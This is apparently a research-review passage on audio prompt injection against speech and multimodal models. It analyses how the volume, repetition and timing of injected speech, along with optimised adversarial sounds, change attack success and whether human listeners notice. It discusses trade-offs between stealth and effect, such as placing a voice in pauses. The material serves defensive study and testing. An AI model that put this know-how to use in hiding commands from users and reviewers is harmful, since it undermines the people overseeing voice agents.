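Lowering a voice's gain from 1 to 0.05 cuts its amplitude to a twentieth. In a spectrogram cell that contains only the voice, the feature value falls by 0.65, about a third of its range. The voice stays far above the floor unless something else in the recording is extremely loud.

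Most cells also contain some of the soundtrack, and there the outcome depends on which sound is stronger. Adding the voice changes the feature by these amounts:

| Voice compared with soundtrack in the same cell | Change in the feature |
|---|---|
| 20 dB weaker | 0.001 |
| Equal | 0.075 |
| 20 dB stronger | 0.50 |

The compression therefore preserves a faint voice in the gaps of a soundtrack but can't recover one masked by a louder sound. Even a noisy soundtrack may have gaps, such as a pause between words or a frequency band without music. A voice much weaker than the soundtrack overall can still be the strongest sound in some cells.

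The formula may also partly explain why extra volume eventually stops helping. Doubling the gain adds 0.15 to the feature in every cell the voice already dominates, so the pattern that distinguishes one word from another stays the same.

Turning the whole recording up or down shifts all the features together and leaves the differences between them unchanged, except near the floor. A defender therefore can't expect to weaken injected speech just by lowering the file's playback level.

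This explanation fits Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder from Whisper large-v3, and Qwen2.5-Omni starts from a similar spectrogram, but Gemini may handle volume differently. More importantly, the formula shows only that information about quiet speech can reach the network, which may not use it. The voice at gain 0.05 had only a tenth of the effect it had at gain 2, so either the soundtrack covered most of it or the model gave it little weight.

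Other designs could make models more or less sensitive to quiet speech. Ahadzi and colleagues built a new input stage for Whisper and tried it with different ways of adjusting level. Replacing Whisper's rescaling with a learned method that adjusts each frequency band according to its recent level cut the word error rate on children's speech from 11.99% to 11.08%. This method boosts quiet sounds that follow a quiet stretch, so it might also boost a faint injected voice during a pause, though the researchers did not test this.

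### Tasks where volume matters less

Hou and colleagues varied the volume of injected audio for five models and found no single pattern. When models rated the quality of a recording, nearly all became steadily less robust as the injected voice got louder. Manipulation may not explain all of that decline. The injected speech is clean and the recordings are deliberately degraded, so a louder voice could make the audio as a whole sound better.

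For gender-stereotyped remarks, the effect of volume varied by model. Phi-4-multimodal became less robust as the volume rose, while GPT-4o-audio's Context Robustness Score stayed near 1 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo's stayed around 0.6. GPT-4o-audio's replies hardly changed at any volume. Qwen-Omni-Turbo's score was very poor, which means its replies changed considerably even when the remark was quiet.

In the emotion-rating task, Qwen2-Audio's robustness varied widely when the injected voice was below −14 dBFS and varied much less above that level. Hou and colleagues interpret this to mean that volume matters little beyond some threshold. That would agree with the flattening on WorldSense, but steadier results are not quite the same as a plateau. Also, −14 dBFS is the level of the injected audio alone, not its strength relative to the user's recording, so the threshold could be different with another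 recording.

Overlap with other sounds may explain some of the difference between these results and Chen and Ghadiyaram's. Hou and colleagues compared injected audio at the beginning and end of a sequence. When nothing else is playing, even fairly quiet speech is intelligible, so raising the volume makes little difference. A busy soundtrack can drown out quiet speech mixed over it.

When an attacker plays speech through the air, its volume at the microphone also depends on distance. In open space, each doubling of the distance lowers the level by about 6 dB, although echoes make the drop smaller indoors. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on voice agents could remain effective across the distances they tested, even though the signal generally weakened with distance. Keeping a device a few metres from an unknown loudspeaker is therefore poor protection. The attacks became gradually less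 successful as the sound arrived from a wider angle.

### Amplitude limits on optimised perturbations

Research on optimised perturbations examines how much an amplitude limit weakens an attack. The results are only loosely comparable to those for injected speech, because lowering the gain plays the same words more quietly, whereas a tighter limit leads to a different computed sound that may make better use of the available amplitude.

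Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, added a computed 3.2-second sound to the start of speech recordings to stop Qwen2-Audio from transcribing them. They designed some versions to silence the model for every recording and others to silence it only for speakers of one gender or language. They then limited the sound's peak amplitude to 0.02, 34 dB below the digital maximum.

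| Goal of the sound | Targeted recordings silenced, no limit | Targeted recordings silenced, peak limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence everyone | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Silence women, transcribe men | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Silence men, transcribe women | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Silence Chinese, transcribe English | 92.6% | 63.7% |
| Silence French, transcribe English | 62.1% | 32.5% |
| Silence English, transcribe French | 85.4% | 21.6% |
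| Silence English, transcribe Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% |

An even tighter limit of 0.005 still silenced 97.2% of recordings when the goal was to silence everyone. The limit also barely weakened a sound that made the model transcribe speech in English when the user had asked for a French translation. But it removed most of the effect when the sound had to silence English and spare another language. Testing only one easy goal would therefore suggest that limiting volume barely weakens an attack.

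Ma and colleagues describe the limited sounds as effectively undetectable to people, but they report no listening test. The sound plays before the speech, so the speech can't cover it. Someone in a quiet room might well hear a few seconds of faint noise.

In Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, the targets are systems that remove noise from speech, and the attacker wants the cleaned-up speech to contain different words. The researchers tested several limits on the perturbation's total energy, using 100 pairs of recordings. For one system, with the other constraints held fixed, the averages were:

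| Signal-to-noise ratio of the altered input | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence | Automatic quality score of the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 dB | 17% | 2.26 |
| 12.9 dB | 20% | 3.19 |
| 21.2 dB | 45% | 4.03 |
| 32.5 dB | 117% | 4.59 |

A low word error rate means that the attack worked, and the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Making the attack 7 dB quieter barely reduced its success and made the input sound noticeably closer to the original. Reducing the volume by another 8 dB more than doubled the errors, and at the tightest limit the attacker's sentence was essentially gone. As with injected speech on WorldSense, how much a quieter attack loses in success depends on its starting volume.

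In one small experiment, however, a quieter attack succeeded more often than a louder one. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played computed sounds through a loudspeaker to a laptop, ten times each. The unconcealed version never produced the exact target transcript, while a quieter, less noticeable version did so four times. The difference could be chance, since each sound was played so few times, although the quieter version also had a lower average word error rate (9%, compared with 44%). It took 11.5 hours to compute and the louder one took one hour, so the extra computation may have improved the attack despite the lower volume. People could still hear the quieter version as noise in the recording.

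## How repetition changes success and detection

Raising the repetition count, the number of times the injected phrase plays, also raises the total speaking time and the coverage, which is the share of the clip during which the injected voice is speaking. If a phrase lasts d seconds and plays n times, without overlapping itself, in a clip of T seconds:

speaking time = n × d

coverage = n × d / T

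Playing a two-second phrase four times takes eight seconds, which is 40% of a 20-second clip but only 10% of an 80-second one.

By default, Chen and Ghadiyaram keep coverage near 100%, and the number of repetitions grows with clip length. In their repetition tests, they fix the number of repetitions instead, so coverage varies from clip to clip.

### Separating count, speaking time and coverage

Within a single clip, coverage and speaking time always rise together, so a test needs clips of different lengths to separate them. Each row of this table changes one quantity and holds the other two fixed:

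| Quantity that changes | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 2-second phrase, 4 plays, 20-second clip | 8-second sentence, 1 play, 20-second clip |
| Coverage | 2-second phrase, 4 plays, 20-second clip | 2-second phrase, 4 plays, 80-second clip |
| Speaking time | 2-second phrase, 4 plays, 20-second clip | 4-second phrase, 4 plays, 40-second clip |

The longer sentences add new words, which could change the result by themselves. A better test of repetition would play four phrases of equal length and volume in both conditions. In the first condition, all four phrases would name the attacker's answer. In the second, one phrase would name it and the other three would be neutral remarks. Longer clips could also make the questions harder or easier, so each clip length needs its own baseline rate, measured without injected speech.

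Testers also have to decide how to set the volume, because repeating speech at a fixed gain adds sound energy, and a higher success rate could come from that energy or from the repetition.

### Four plays at gain 1 against one play at gain 2

One of Chen and Ghadiyaram's comparisons on MMA-Bench comes close to holding the energy fixed. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with these two settings:

| Setting | Accuracy, audio questions | Accuracy, visual questions | RMS increase |
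|---|---|---|---|
| Four plays at gain 1 | 42.2% | 60.1% | 0.033 |
| One play at gain 2 | 52.6% | 63.4% | 0.038 |

A waveform's energy is the sum of its squared samples, so two mixes of the same length with equal energy have equal RMS. If the copies don't overlap and the voice is uncorrelated with the soundtrack, the energies add:

energy of mix = energy of original + n × g² × E

Playing a phrase n times at gain g adds n × g² × E of energy, where E is the energy of one play at gain 1. Four plays at gain 1 and one play at gain 2 both add 4E, so they should increase the RMS by the same amount. For example, if a ten-second clip has an RMS of 0.1 and a two-second phrase also has an RMS of 0.1 at gain 1, either setting raises the RMS of the whole clip to 0.134.

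The measured increases differ by more than rounding can explain. If all the clips were alike, the gap would mean that the four plays added only as much energy as 3.0 to 3.5 full ones. Short clips may have cut off the last copy, since a three-second phrase fits into ten seconds only three and a third times. Chance correlation between the voice and the soundtrack could also contribute, because it affects one loud play differently from four quieter ones at different moments. Clipping would have reduced the gap by removing energy from the louder voice.

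Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that repetition lowers accuracy more than extra gain does, and with a smaller increase in loudness. The loudness claim is weak, because the formula predicts the same RMS for both. More interestingly, the model did worse when nearly the same energy was spread over four quieter plays. Average accuracy fell to 51.2% with four plays at gain 1, but only to 52.9% at gain 8, which adds 16 times as much energy if the phrase plays once.

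The evidence for the advantage is much stronger on audio questions than on visual ones. The percentages in the main MMA-Bench test are consistent with about 655 questions of each type. If this test used the same number, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two settings would be about five points, or less because both settings use the same questions. The 10.4-point gap on audio questions is therefore probably real, while the 3.3-point gap on visual questions could be due to chance. The published figures give only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the extra errors were the answer the attacker wanted.

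### From one play to fifty on WorldSense

Chen and Ghadiyaram report attack success rates for their repetition sweep on WorldSense. They changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their defaults, so the gain was presumably 2.

| Model | Attack success rate, 1 play | Attack success rate, 50 plays | Accuracy, 1 play | Accuracy, 50 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.04% | 61.67% | 33.69% | 22.14% |
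| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.53% | 45.85% | 47.89% | 37.36% |

The first play raised the attack success rate more than the next 49 combined. Compared with the clean rates in the main test, the first play added 26.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 17.0 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other 49 added 17.6 and 14.3 points, or about a third of a point each on average. A defence that removed most of the copies but missed one would leave much of the attack's effect in place.

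Some clips may not have contained all 50 plays. Fifty copies of a three-second phrase take 150 seconds, and the paper doesn't explain what happened in shorter clips. If the copies stopped when the clip ended, a 60-second clip would have contained the same injected speech at 20 plays as at 50. The result for 50 plays is also close to the 60.57% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in the main test, where the phrase filled every clip.

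The WorldSense results support spreading energy out over concentrating it less strongly than the MMA-Bench results do. Going from one play to 50 adds 17 dB of injected energy if all the copies fit. On that basis, attack success rose by 1.0 points per dB for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 0.8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The volume sweep averaged only 0.72 and 0.28 points per dB, but much of it covered high gains, where extra volume had little effect. Between gains of 0.5 and 2, with the upper point taken from the main test, the slopes were about 1.2 and 0.7, so extra volume in that range raised success by a similar amount per dB to repetition.

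Another rough check compares speech repeated to fill the clip at gain 0.5 with a single play at gain 2. The quieter, continuous speech had the higher attack success rate, by about two percentage points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and eight for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two settings add equal energy when 16 copies fill the clip. In longer clips, the continuous speech adds more energy, which may explain part of the difference.

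### Why more plays might sway a model

Several mechanisms could explain why repetition works, but no one has tested any of them directly with injected speech. The simplest is that more copies cover more of the original sound. This would fit the larger drop on MMA-Bench's audio questions, which ask about the sound itself. Random speech barely changed accuracy on WorldSense, but those questions also come with pictures and often don't depend on one sound. Repeating a neutral phrase four times on MMA-Bench would show how much of the drop comes from covering the soundtrack.

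Repetition also gives the voice more chances to fall in a gap in the soundtrack. Audio encoders compress differences in volume, so doubling the gain changes little in the parts of the spectrogram that the voice already dominates, whereas another copy puts the words at a different point in the soundtrack. If this is why repetition helps, extra plays should help most when the voice is faint and the soundtrack is busy.

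A third possibility is that longer speech receives more of the model's attention, meaning the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured these weights in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench's audio questions. When the attack covered 25% of the clip, the attacked stretch received about 40% of the attention given to audio, and the model answered 448 of 1,300 questions correctly (34%). When the attack covered 50%, the attacked stretch received about 66% of that attention, and the model answered 227 of 1,301 correctly (17%).

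At each duration, the model gave the attacked stretch a smaller share of its attention when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the errors. The study also doesn't report how many times the phrase played, so the drop in accuracy may reflect coverage, the number of repetitions or added energy. Duration mattered much less for on-screen text. When its coverage doubled from 25% to 50%, accuracy on visual questions fell only from 82% to 77%.

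The model might also treat a repeated claim as more credible. People do this, and psychologists call it the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that hearing or reading a statement makes it seem truer later, even without evidence, and that more exposures strengthen the effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had language models rate social media statements. Repetition raised the truth ratings of every model except GPT-5-nano, which also rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

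Those models rated written statements, which is quite different from answering a question about a video. If repeating injected speech works by making the false claim more credible, four copies of the claim should succeed more often than one copy followed by three neutral remarks at the same volume. But the same result could occur because the model has more chances to make out the words. To separate the two explanations, testers could use speech so clear that the model transcribes it correctly after one play.

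### Repeated chances to notice

Each copy gives a listener another chance to notice the voice. If the chance of noticing one copy is p, and each copy gives an independent chance, the chance of noticing at least one of n copies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each repeated copy gives listeners another chance to notice the injected speech. This effect is called probability summation, an idea that *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* credits to Pirenne. For example, if listeners had a 20% chance of noticing each copy independently, they would notice at least one 36% of the time with two copies, 59% with four and 89% with ten.

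Detections of real copies are unlikely to be independent. If the same listeners miss every copy, perhaps because they are concentrating on something else, the detection rate after four plays stays at 20%. If different listeners notice each copy, the rate reaches 80%. It can go higher if hearing one copy makes the next easier to notice.

In Dalton and Fraenkel's *Gorillas we have missed*, repeating a phrase did little for people whose attention was elsewhere, and many missed every repetition. A man repeating "I'm a gorilla" was audible for 19 seconds. Of 20 people following a conversation between two women, six reported the gorilla afterwards, two reported only an extra voice, and 12 reported neither. All 20 heard him when they listened again for anything unusual. Of another 20 people, who followed a conversation between two men, 18 noticed him the first time.

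Repetition can also reveal a sound that listeners can't pick out from a single play. In *Recovering sound sources from embedded repetition*, McDermott, Wrobleski and Oxenham (2011) mixed unfamiliar artificial sounds together, then played a single sound and asked listeners whether it had been in the mixture. After one mixture, listeners did no better than chance. They did significantly better when the target sound was repeated in a second mixture with a different background, and their performance levelled off at about five mixtures. The formula for independent chances can't produce this result, because if the chance of detecting each copy is zero, adding copies leaves the total chance at zero.

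The benefit depended on the background changing. Playing an identical mixture ten times didn't help, because listeners heard the whole mixture as one repeating sound. Long gaps between appearances of the target also weakened the effect. A phrase that repeats in quick succession over changing dialogue might therefore be easier to notice than the formula predicts. But speech is longer and much more familiar than these sounds, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

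Listeners can pick out repeated sounds even when they are busy. In *Sound Segregation via Embedded Repetition Is Robust to Inattention* (Masutomi, Barascud and colleagues, 2015), people recognised a repeated sound well while doing demanding tasks such as tracking four of twelve moving dots. This is compatible with the gorilla result because these participants knew they would be asked about the sounds, and the researchers had excluded the roughly 30% of candidates who couldn't do the listening task after practice. A user who doesn't expect a second voice is more like Dalton and Fraenkel's listeners.

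Hearing distorted speech a second time helps listeners understand the words only slightly. In *Predictive processing increases intelligibility of acoustically distorted speech*, listeners identified 44.6% of distorted sentences on first hearing and 52.9% on second hearing. Two independent chances to identify each sentence would have given 69%. When listeners heard a clear version in between, they identified 40.8% of the distorted sentences before it and 94.6% after. A reviewer who already suspects what the voice is saying may therefore understand far more than one who just replays the clip.

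### Whether repetition is harder to detect than volume

Another weakness of the formula for independent chances is that it counts only hits, while more listening time also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a listener reports a voice for 20% of single copies and for 5% of equally long stretches without one, which gives a d′ of 0.8. If the listener says "yes" after any suspicious stretch, four copies raise the hit rate to 59%, but the false-alarm rate also rises to 19%, so d′ increases only to 1.1.

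A listener who pools the evidence from all four copies before deciding can do better. In theory, d′ then grows with the square root of the count:

d′ after n copies = √n × d′ after one copy

Four copies would raise d′ from 0.8 to 1.6. In *Sequential Observations of Signals in Noise*, Swets found this growth for tones when the background noise changed with each presentation. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall concluded that people can pool evidence this way, although some kinds of training lead them to make a separate decision each time.

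Swets and Birdsall also found that d′ rose roughly linearly with the energy of a single tone, at least in the middle of the range. If d′ for speech were proportional to energy, doubling the gain would quadruple d′, while playing the phrase four times at the original gain would only double it. This is the best theoretical argument that repeating a phrase is harder to detect than making it louder when the total energy is the same. It assumes that a listener treats speech like a tone of known pitch and timing.

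People who don't know what to listen for may gain more from a second copy than the square-root rule predicts. Hussain and Bennett (2026), in *Signal detection under multiple observations*, found a similar effect in vision, for striped patterns that viewers couldn't anticipate but that stayed the same throughout a trial. They didn't find it for noise textures, so it is hard to predict whether it would occur with a voice.

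Chen and Ghadiyaram use automatic measures to support their claim that repetition offers the best balance between effect and stealth. The claim holds for RMS increase, and they report that it also holds for target recall, but four plays is the most conspicuous setting by spectral flatness. Target recall also doesn't reflect how many times the recogniser finds the word. A transcript that contains "horse" four times scores 100%, the same as one that contains it once, even though the repeated word is more suspicious.

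The listener study can't show how repetition affects detection, because it varied volume and not repetition. Its description omits how many times the phrase played in each clip. If the phrase played four times at gain 0.05, and listeners had the same independent chance of noticing each copy, the 22.7% noticed rate would correspond to about a 6% chance per copy.

Listeners in the study nearly always noticed the voice at gains of 0.5 and 2, which suggests that both settings in the MMA-Bench comparison would be easy to hear. Four plays at gain 1 may be a better attack than one play at gain 2, but listeners would probably still notice it.

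A useful listening test would compare equal-energy settings at lower volumes, where listeners notice some clips and miss others. It could compare one play at gain 0.2 with four plays at gain 0.1, and include one play at gain 0.1 to show what the extra copies add. Listeners would press a button as soon as they heard an added voice, which would show whether people who missed the first copy noticed a later one. Unchanged clips of the same length would give the false-alarm rate. Running the model on the same clips would show whether the setting that works better on the model is also the one that people notice less.

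## How timing changes success and detection

Start time is how far into the recording the injected phrase begins, in seconds or as a share of the clip. Order is whether the phrase comes before or after something else in the audio, such as the user's request. Overlap is how much of the user's speech has the injected voice playing over it. Liu and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

overlap ratio = time during which both voices speak / length of the user's speech

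Sliding one phrase along a recording can change all of these at once. Suppose a user speaks to an assistant from second 3 to second 7, and the injected phrase lasts two seconds:

| Phrase starts at | Order | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Before the request | 0% |
| 2 s | Begins just before the request | 25% |
| 4 s | During the request | 50% |
| 8 s | After the request | 0% |

If the phrase worked better at 8 seconds than at 4, the reason could be the later start, the order of the phrase and the spoken request, or the lack of overlap between them. Start time is easier to study in videos with a typed question because they have no spoken request.

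### Moving one unchanged waveform

To test start time, an experimenter generates the phrase once and adds the same saved file at each position with the same gain. The latest usable start is the clip's length minus the phrase's length. A later start would cut off the end of the phrase, which often contains the attacker's answer. If the files are uncompressed, subtracting the original clip from each mixed recording should leave the same waveform, shifted in time.

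Some models require particular spacing between repetitions. Qwen2.5-Omni processes audio in two-second chunks, so a two-second phrase fills one chunk if it starts at second 2 but straddles two if it starts at second 3. Starting the phrase every two seconds means it is split the same way each time.

Moving the injected phrase to a new time also puts it over a different part of the soundtrack. Experimenters can't avoid this in natural clips, but they can record the signal-to-noise ratio while the phrase plays and compare positions where that ratio is similar. Adding a harmless sentence at the same positions shows how much any speech there would affect the answers. The phrase should also play only once, so that a new start time changes when the model hears it.

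### Start time on MMA-Bench and WorldSense

On MMA-Bench, injected speech was slightly more effective when it started later. When Chen and Ghadiyaram moved the start from the beginning of the clip to 80% of the way through, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 18.67% to 23.77% on audio questions and from 15.28% to 19.60% on visual ones. The percentages are consistent with 648 questions of each type, so the attack succeeded on 33 more audio questions and 28 more visual ones. Both increases are just above the roughly four percentage points that sampling error could produce.

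Chen and Ghadiyaram suggest that later speech has more influence because it comes closer to the model's final decision. The soundtracks might also be quieter towards the end, which would make the phrase clearer. Cutting the phrase short would probably have made the late position less effective. The latest start was 8 seconds into clips of about 10 seconds, so any phrase longer than 2 seconds would have lost its ending, where the script names the attacker's answer.

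Other work suggests that the position of injected speech in a clip may matter. *Not in Sync* (2025) tested how well models could identify when a sound occurred, placing the sound at five points from the start of a clip to the end. Voxtral made larger errors near both ends, while Qwen2-Audio's errors were less regular and were sensitive to sounds near the end. Locating a sound is a different task from resisting a false claim, but the results suggest that models don't process every part of a clip equally well.

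On WorldSense, the start time of the injected speech made almost no difference to attack success. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's attack success rate stayed between 61.85% and 61.97%, a range of about two questions out of 1,585. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed between 46.09% and 47.41%, with no steady trend. Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that in long videos full of speech, the exact start time matters less than how prominent the false claim is and how often it is repeated.

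However, these rates are too high for a phrase that played only once. In the repetition sweep, a single play gave 44.04% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 31.53% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The position results are much closer to the 60.57% and 48.33% from the main test, where the phrase filled the clip. Judging by the rates, the position test probably kept the default of repeating the phrase throughout. If so, each model received much the same speech in every condition, and the test would have hidden any effect of start time.

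By contrast, the MMA-Bench position rates are well below the main test's rates of 34.93% on audio questions and 24.27% on visual ones, which suggests that the phrase did not fill the clips in the position test. The two benchmarks may therefore disagree only because they tested different things.

### One phrase at three positions in 100 clips

Chen and Ghadiyaram also ran a more controlled test, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had to name the sound class of 100 videos from AudioSet, a collection of clips labelled by the sounds they contain. They tested one injected sentence that named a wrong class and a harmless one that described the clip as a recording. For each video, they placed the same waveform of the sentence early, in the middle or late, at the same gain. They also measured how much of the model's attention to audio went to the seconds in which the sentence played.

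| Added sentence | Position | Accuracy | Share of audio attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55% | – |
| Misleading | Early | 23% | 42.8% |
| Misleading | Middle | 23% | 43.9% |
| Misleading | Late | 23% | 50.6% |
| Harmless | Early | 48% | 32.3% |
| Harmless | Middle | 51% | 33.5% |
| Harmless | Late | 49% | 38.6% |

The misleading sentence lowered accuracy by 32 points wherever it played, compared with only four to seven points for the harmless one. The false claim probably caused most of the 32-point drop, although the two sentences also differ in length.

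The identical accuracies are good evidence that start time has no large effect on this task, but a small effect is still possible. With 100 videos, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two positions is about 12 points if the answers at one position are unrelated to those at the other. Using the same videos at each position narrows the margin, but an effect of four or five points, like the one on MMA-Bench, could still be missed.

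The model got 23 videos right with early speech and 23 with late speech, but these may not be the same videos, so timing could have changed individual answers without changing the total. The test also reports accuracy, whereas the MMA-Bench result is how often the model gave the attacker's answer. Late speech could have made the model choose the attacker's answer more often when it was wrong, without changing accuracy.

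### What the attention shares can show

The attention figures in the table come from this calculation:

share = attention to audio while the sentence plays / attention to all audio

Chen and Ghadiyaram measured attention from the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers, in three of its 28 layers. Those layers gave a larger share of their audio attention to late speech. The same happened with the harmless sentence, so the increase isn't specific to false claims.

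The model may give more attention to the end of any clip. Measuring attention to the same early, middle and late seconds of the unaltered recordings would test this, but the published figures don't include that baseline. They also combine attention to the injected sentence with attention to the soundtrack underneath it, because the two play at the same time.

The seconds containing the injected sentence can also receive a larger share of the audio attention while receiving less of the model's total attention. Suppose audio receives 10% of all attention when the sentence comes early and 8% when it comes late, with the rest going to the pictures and text. If those seconds receive 43% of the audio attention in the early case and 51% in the late case, they would receive 4.3% of all attention early and about 4.1% late.

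Attention carries some information about whether the attack worked. In a separate analysis of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench, Chen and Ghadiyaram trained a classifier to predict from attention whether an answer was correct. For injected speech and audio questions, its accuracy was 74.65% on sound classes it hadn't seen, compared with 61.62% for a classifier trained on shuffled labels. For visual questions, the advantage was only 1.35 percentage points.

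A higher share of attention on the attack is poor evidence of a stronger attack when the attack's position has also changed. On AudioSet, moving the misleading sentence from early to late raised the share by nearly eight points without changing accuracy. By comparison, the share fell by an average of five points when a warning in the prompt turned 16 wrong answers about audio into right ones.

### Before or after the other audio

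Hou and colleagues tested order by putting the injected audio before or after the user's recording. In their summary, they describe the beginning as an especially effective position, but their detailed results are more mixed. One position was consistently better across models when a spoken question competed with the typed one, or when the model rated emotion. Other scenarios had no common pattern. Because the user's question was typed, these results can't show whether an attacker should speak before or after a spoken request.

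They also added a sentence meant to make the model favour the injected audio, either before or after it. The sentence usually did more harm when it came before the audio, and Qwen2-Audio's performance fell by more than 10% with that arrangement. The wording may partly explain this, because at least one of the sentences introduces whatever comes next and makes little sense after the injected audio.

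The order of recordings can affect a model's answers even without an attack, and which position it favours depends on the question. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio compared pairs of recordings in both orders. It tended to favour the first recording when judging speech quality, but when asked which speaker was faster, it chose whichever recording came second in both orders for 49.2% of pairs.

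Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Put It Matters*, tested five newer models on ten tasks, such as picking the longest of five recordings. Each recording had a neutral label that moved with it, so the correct answer stayed the same. The researchers used five orders per question, and every recording appeared once in every position. They summarised the effect as a position gap:

position gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

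The gaps ranged from 5.8 to 13.8 points. Chance would produce some gap, since one position will nearly always score highest, but tests comparing answers to the same questions found a significant effect for all five models. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did best when the correct recording came first, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst.

Position effects can partly cancel when results from different kinds of question are combined. When asked for the longest recording, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12.3 points less accurate if the correct recording came first than if it came later. When asked for the shortest, it was 15.0 points more accurate if the correct recording came first. The position gap was 24.4 points for the longest-recording questions and 18.1 points for the shortest-recording questions, but 10.8 points when the two were combined. Tests of injected speech could miss position effects in the same way if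 they report one average across many kinds of question.

The design suits tests of injected speech, but moving a recording also changes its neighbours and the amount of audio before it, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the effect to position alone. When they sent the same prompt to a model twice with its randomness setting at zero, between 6.8% and 16.2% of answers switched between right and wrong, depending on the model and task. Experimenters should therefore run each order several times before treating a changed answer as an effect of position.

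### Speaking over the user

Liu and colleagues found that, overall, attack success held steady or rose as the injected voice overlapped more with the user's speech. They ran 2,000 mixed recordings through 11 agents and grouped the 22,000 results into four bands of overlap. Completion of the user's own task fell steadily as overlap increased, often to below 20% when overlap exceeded 75%. Without an attack, the agents completed an average of 75.95% of tasks.

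Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success to the combined energy of the two voices. But this analysis compares different recordings, and those with more overlap may also have longer commands, shorter requests or different kinds of distortion. Even a high overlap ratio can leave much of the command clear. If a six-second command starts at the same moment as a three-second request, the ratio is 100%, but half of the command plays after the user has finished, and the agent could be following that half.

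Experimenters could expose such cases by reporting the share of the injected speech that the user covers, as well as the overlap ratio. Better still, they could vary when one command starts relative to one request, and repeat this for many pairs. They should include equal overlaps at the start and end of the request, because covering the user's first words may have a different effect from covering the last ones.

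Users may notice an attack because their own task fails. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may check what the assistant did instead, though perhaps only after it has carried out the attacker's command. A failure should look more suspicious when the agent rarely fails otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro failed users' tasks about eight times as often under attack as without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed more than half of users' tasks even without an attack, and only about 1.5 times as many under attack. Users of an agent that weak are used to failures, so they have little reason to suspect an attacker.

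### Pauses and masking

RMS increase is an average over the whole clip, so it depends little on where a phrase falls, but a listener may notice a large difference. For example, a soundtrack might have an RMS of 0.1 while people talk and 0.005 when they pause. An injected voice with an RMS of 0.02 would be 14 dB weaker than the talking but 12 dB stronger than the sound in the pause. Moving the voice into the pause would therefore increase its strength relative to the soundtrack by 26 dB, as much as raising the gain from 0.05 to 1.

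Other sound makes a voice harder to hear through simultaneous masking, in which one sound raises the level that another must reach to be audible at the same moment. The effect is strongest when the two sounds have similar frequencies, and a loud low sound masks higher sounds better than a loud high sound masks lower ones. A rumbling engine may therefore leave much of a voice audible, while a crowd of talkers covers the voice's frequencies. Competing speech also makes it hard to tell which words belong to which speaker, even when both voices are loud enough to hear.

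A sound can also mask another that comes shortly before or after it. In forward masking, a loud sound makes a faint one harder to hear for up to about a fifth of a second after the loud sound stops. Backward masking, in which a later sound obscures an earlier one, usually works over an even shorter interval. A slammed door could hide the first syllable of a two-second phrase that follows it, but not the rest. To hide the whole phrase, the covering sound has to continue while the phrase plays, and even continuous talk dips briefly between syllables and words.

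An injected voice should be easier for both listeners and the model to pick up during a pause. Louder sound can cover a faint voice in the model's input too, so hiding the voice from people may also hide it from the model. Chen and Ghadiyaram's listening study varied volume but not start time, so it can't show whether placing the voice under louder sound affects listeners or the model more. Measuring this would require testing the same waveform in a pause and under speech, at matched points in the clip, with both listeners and models.

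### How delay weakens a computed sound

Timing matters more when the added sound has to fit the speech it covers. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) describes a privacy tool that plays a quiet computed sound to stop DeepSpeech from transcribing a conversation. The speaker has moved on by the time a program has analysed live speech, so the tool uses the last two seconds to predict a sound that will disrupt what comes next. It raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%, while people transcribing the same speech made only 4% more errors.

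An attack can be much less effective when its sound is poorly matched to the speech it plays over. An older method pushed the word error rate to 100.9% when it could analyse a whole recording in advance. When Chiquier and colleagues computed the sound from one stretch of speech and played it over a later one, the rate was only 20.5%. Their own system also depended on a good match. The word error rate it caused fell from 80.2% to 35.0% when they played a sound made for one speaker over another speaker's recording.

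Chiquier and colleagues then took a version trained for no delay and played its sounds later and later, which lowered the word error rate. Part of this drop was inevitable because a late start leaves the first words uncovered, so a one-second delay exposes a tenth of a ten-second recording. They adjusted for the lost time and still found a decline, though they describe it as "not severe".

Injected speech doesn't need this kind of match, because a spoken sentence that starts a second late still contains the same words. It loses effect only if the new position changes how well the model recognizes those words or how it interprets them. An unpredictable delay could therefore disrupt a computed sound without disrupting an ordinary spoken command.

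## Comparing settings on success and detectability together

A setting is one combination of gain, number of plays and start time. If one setting misleads the model more often than another and is harder to detect, it is the better attack. Often, though, the more effective setting is easier to detect, which a table of success rates doesn't show. Testers can show both measures by plotting each setting as a point, with detectability on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis.

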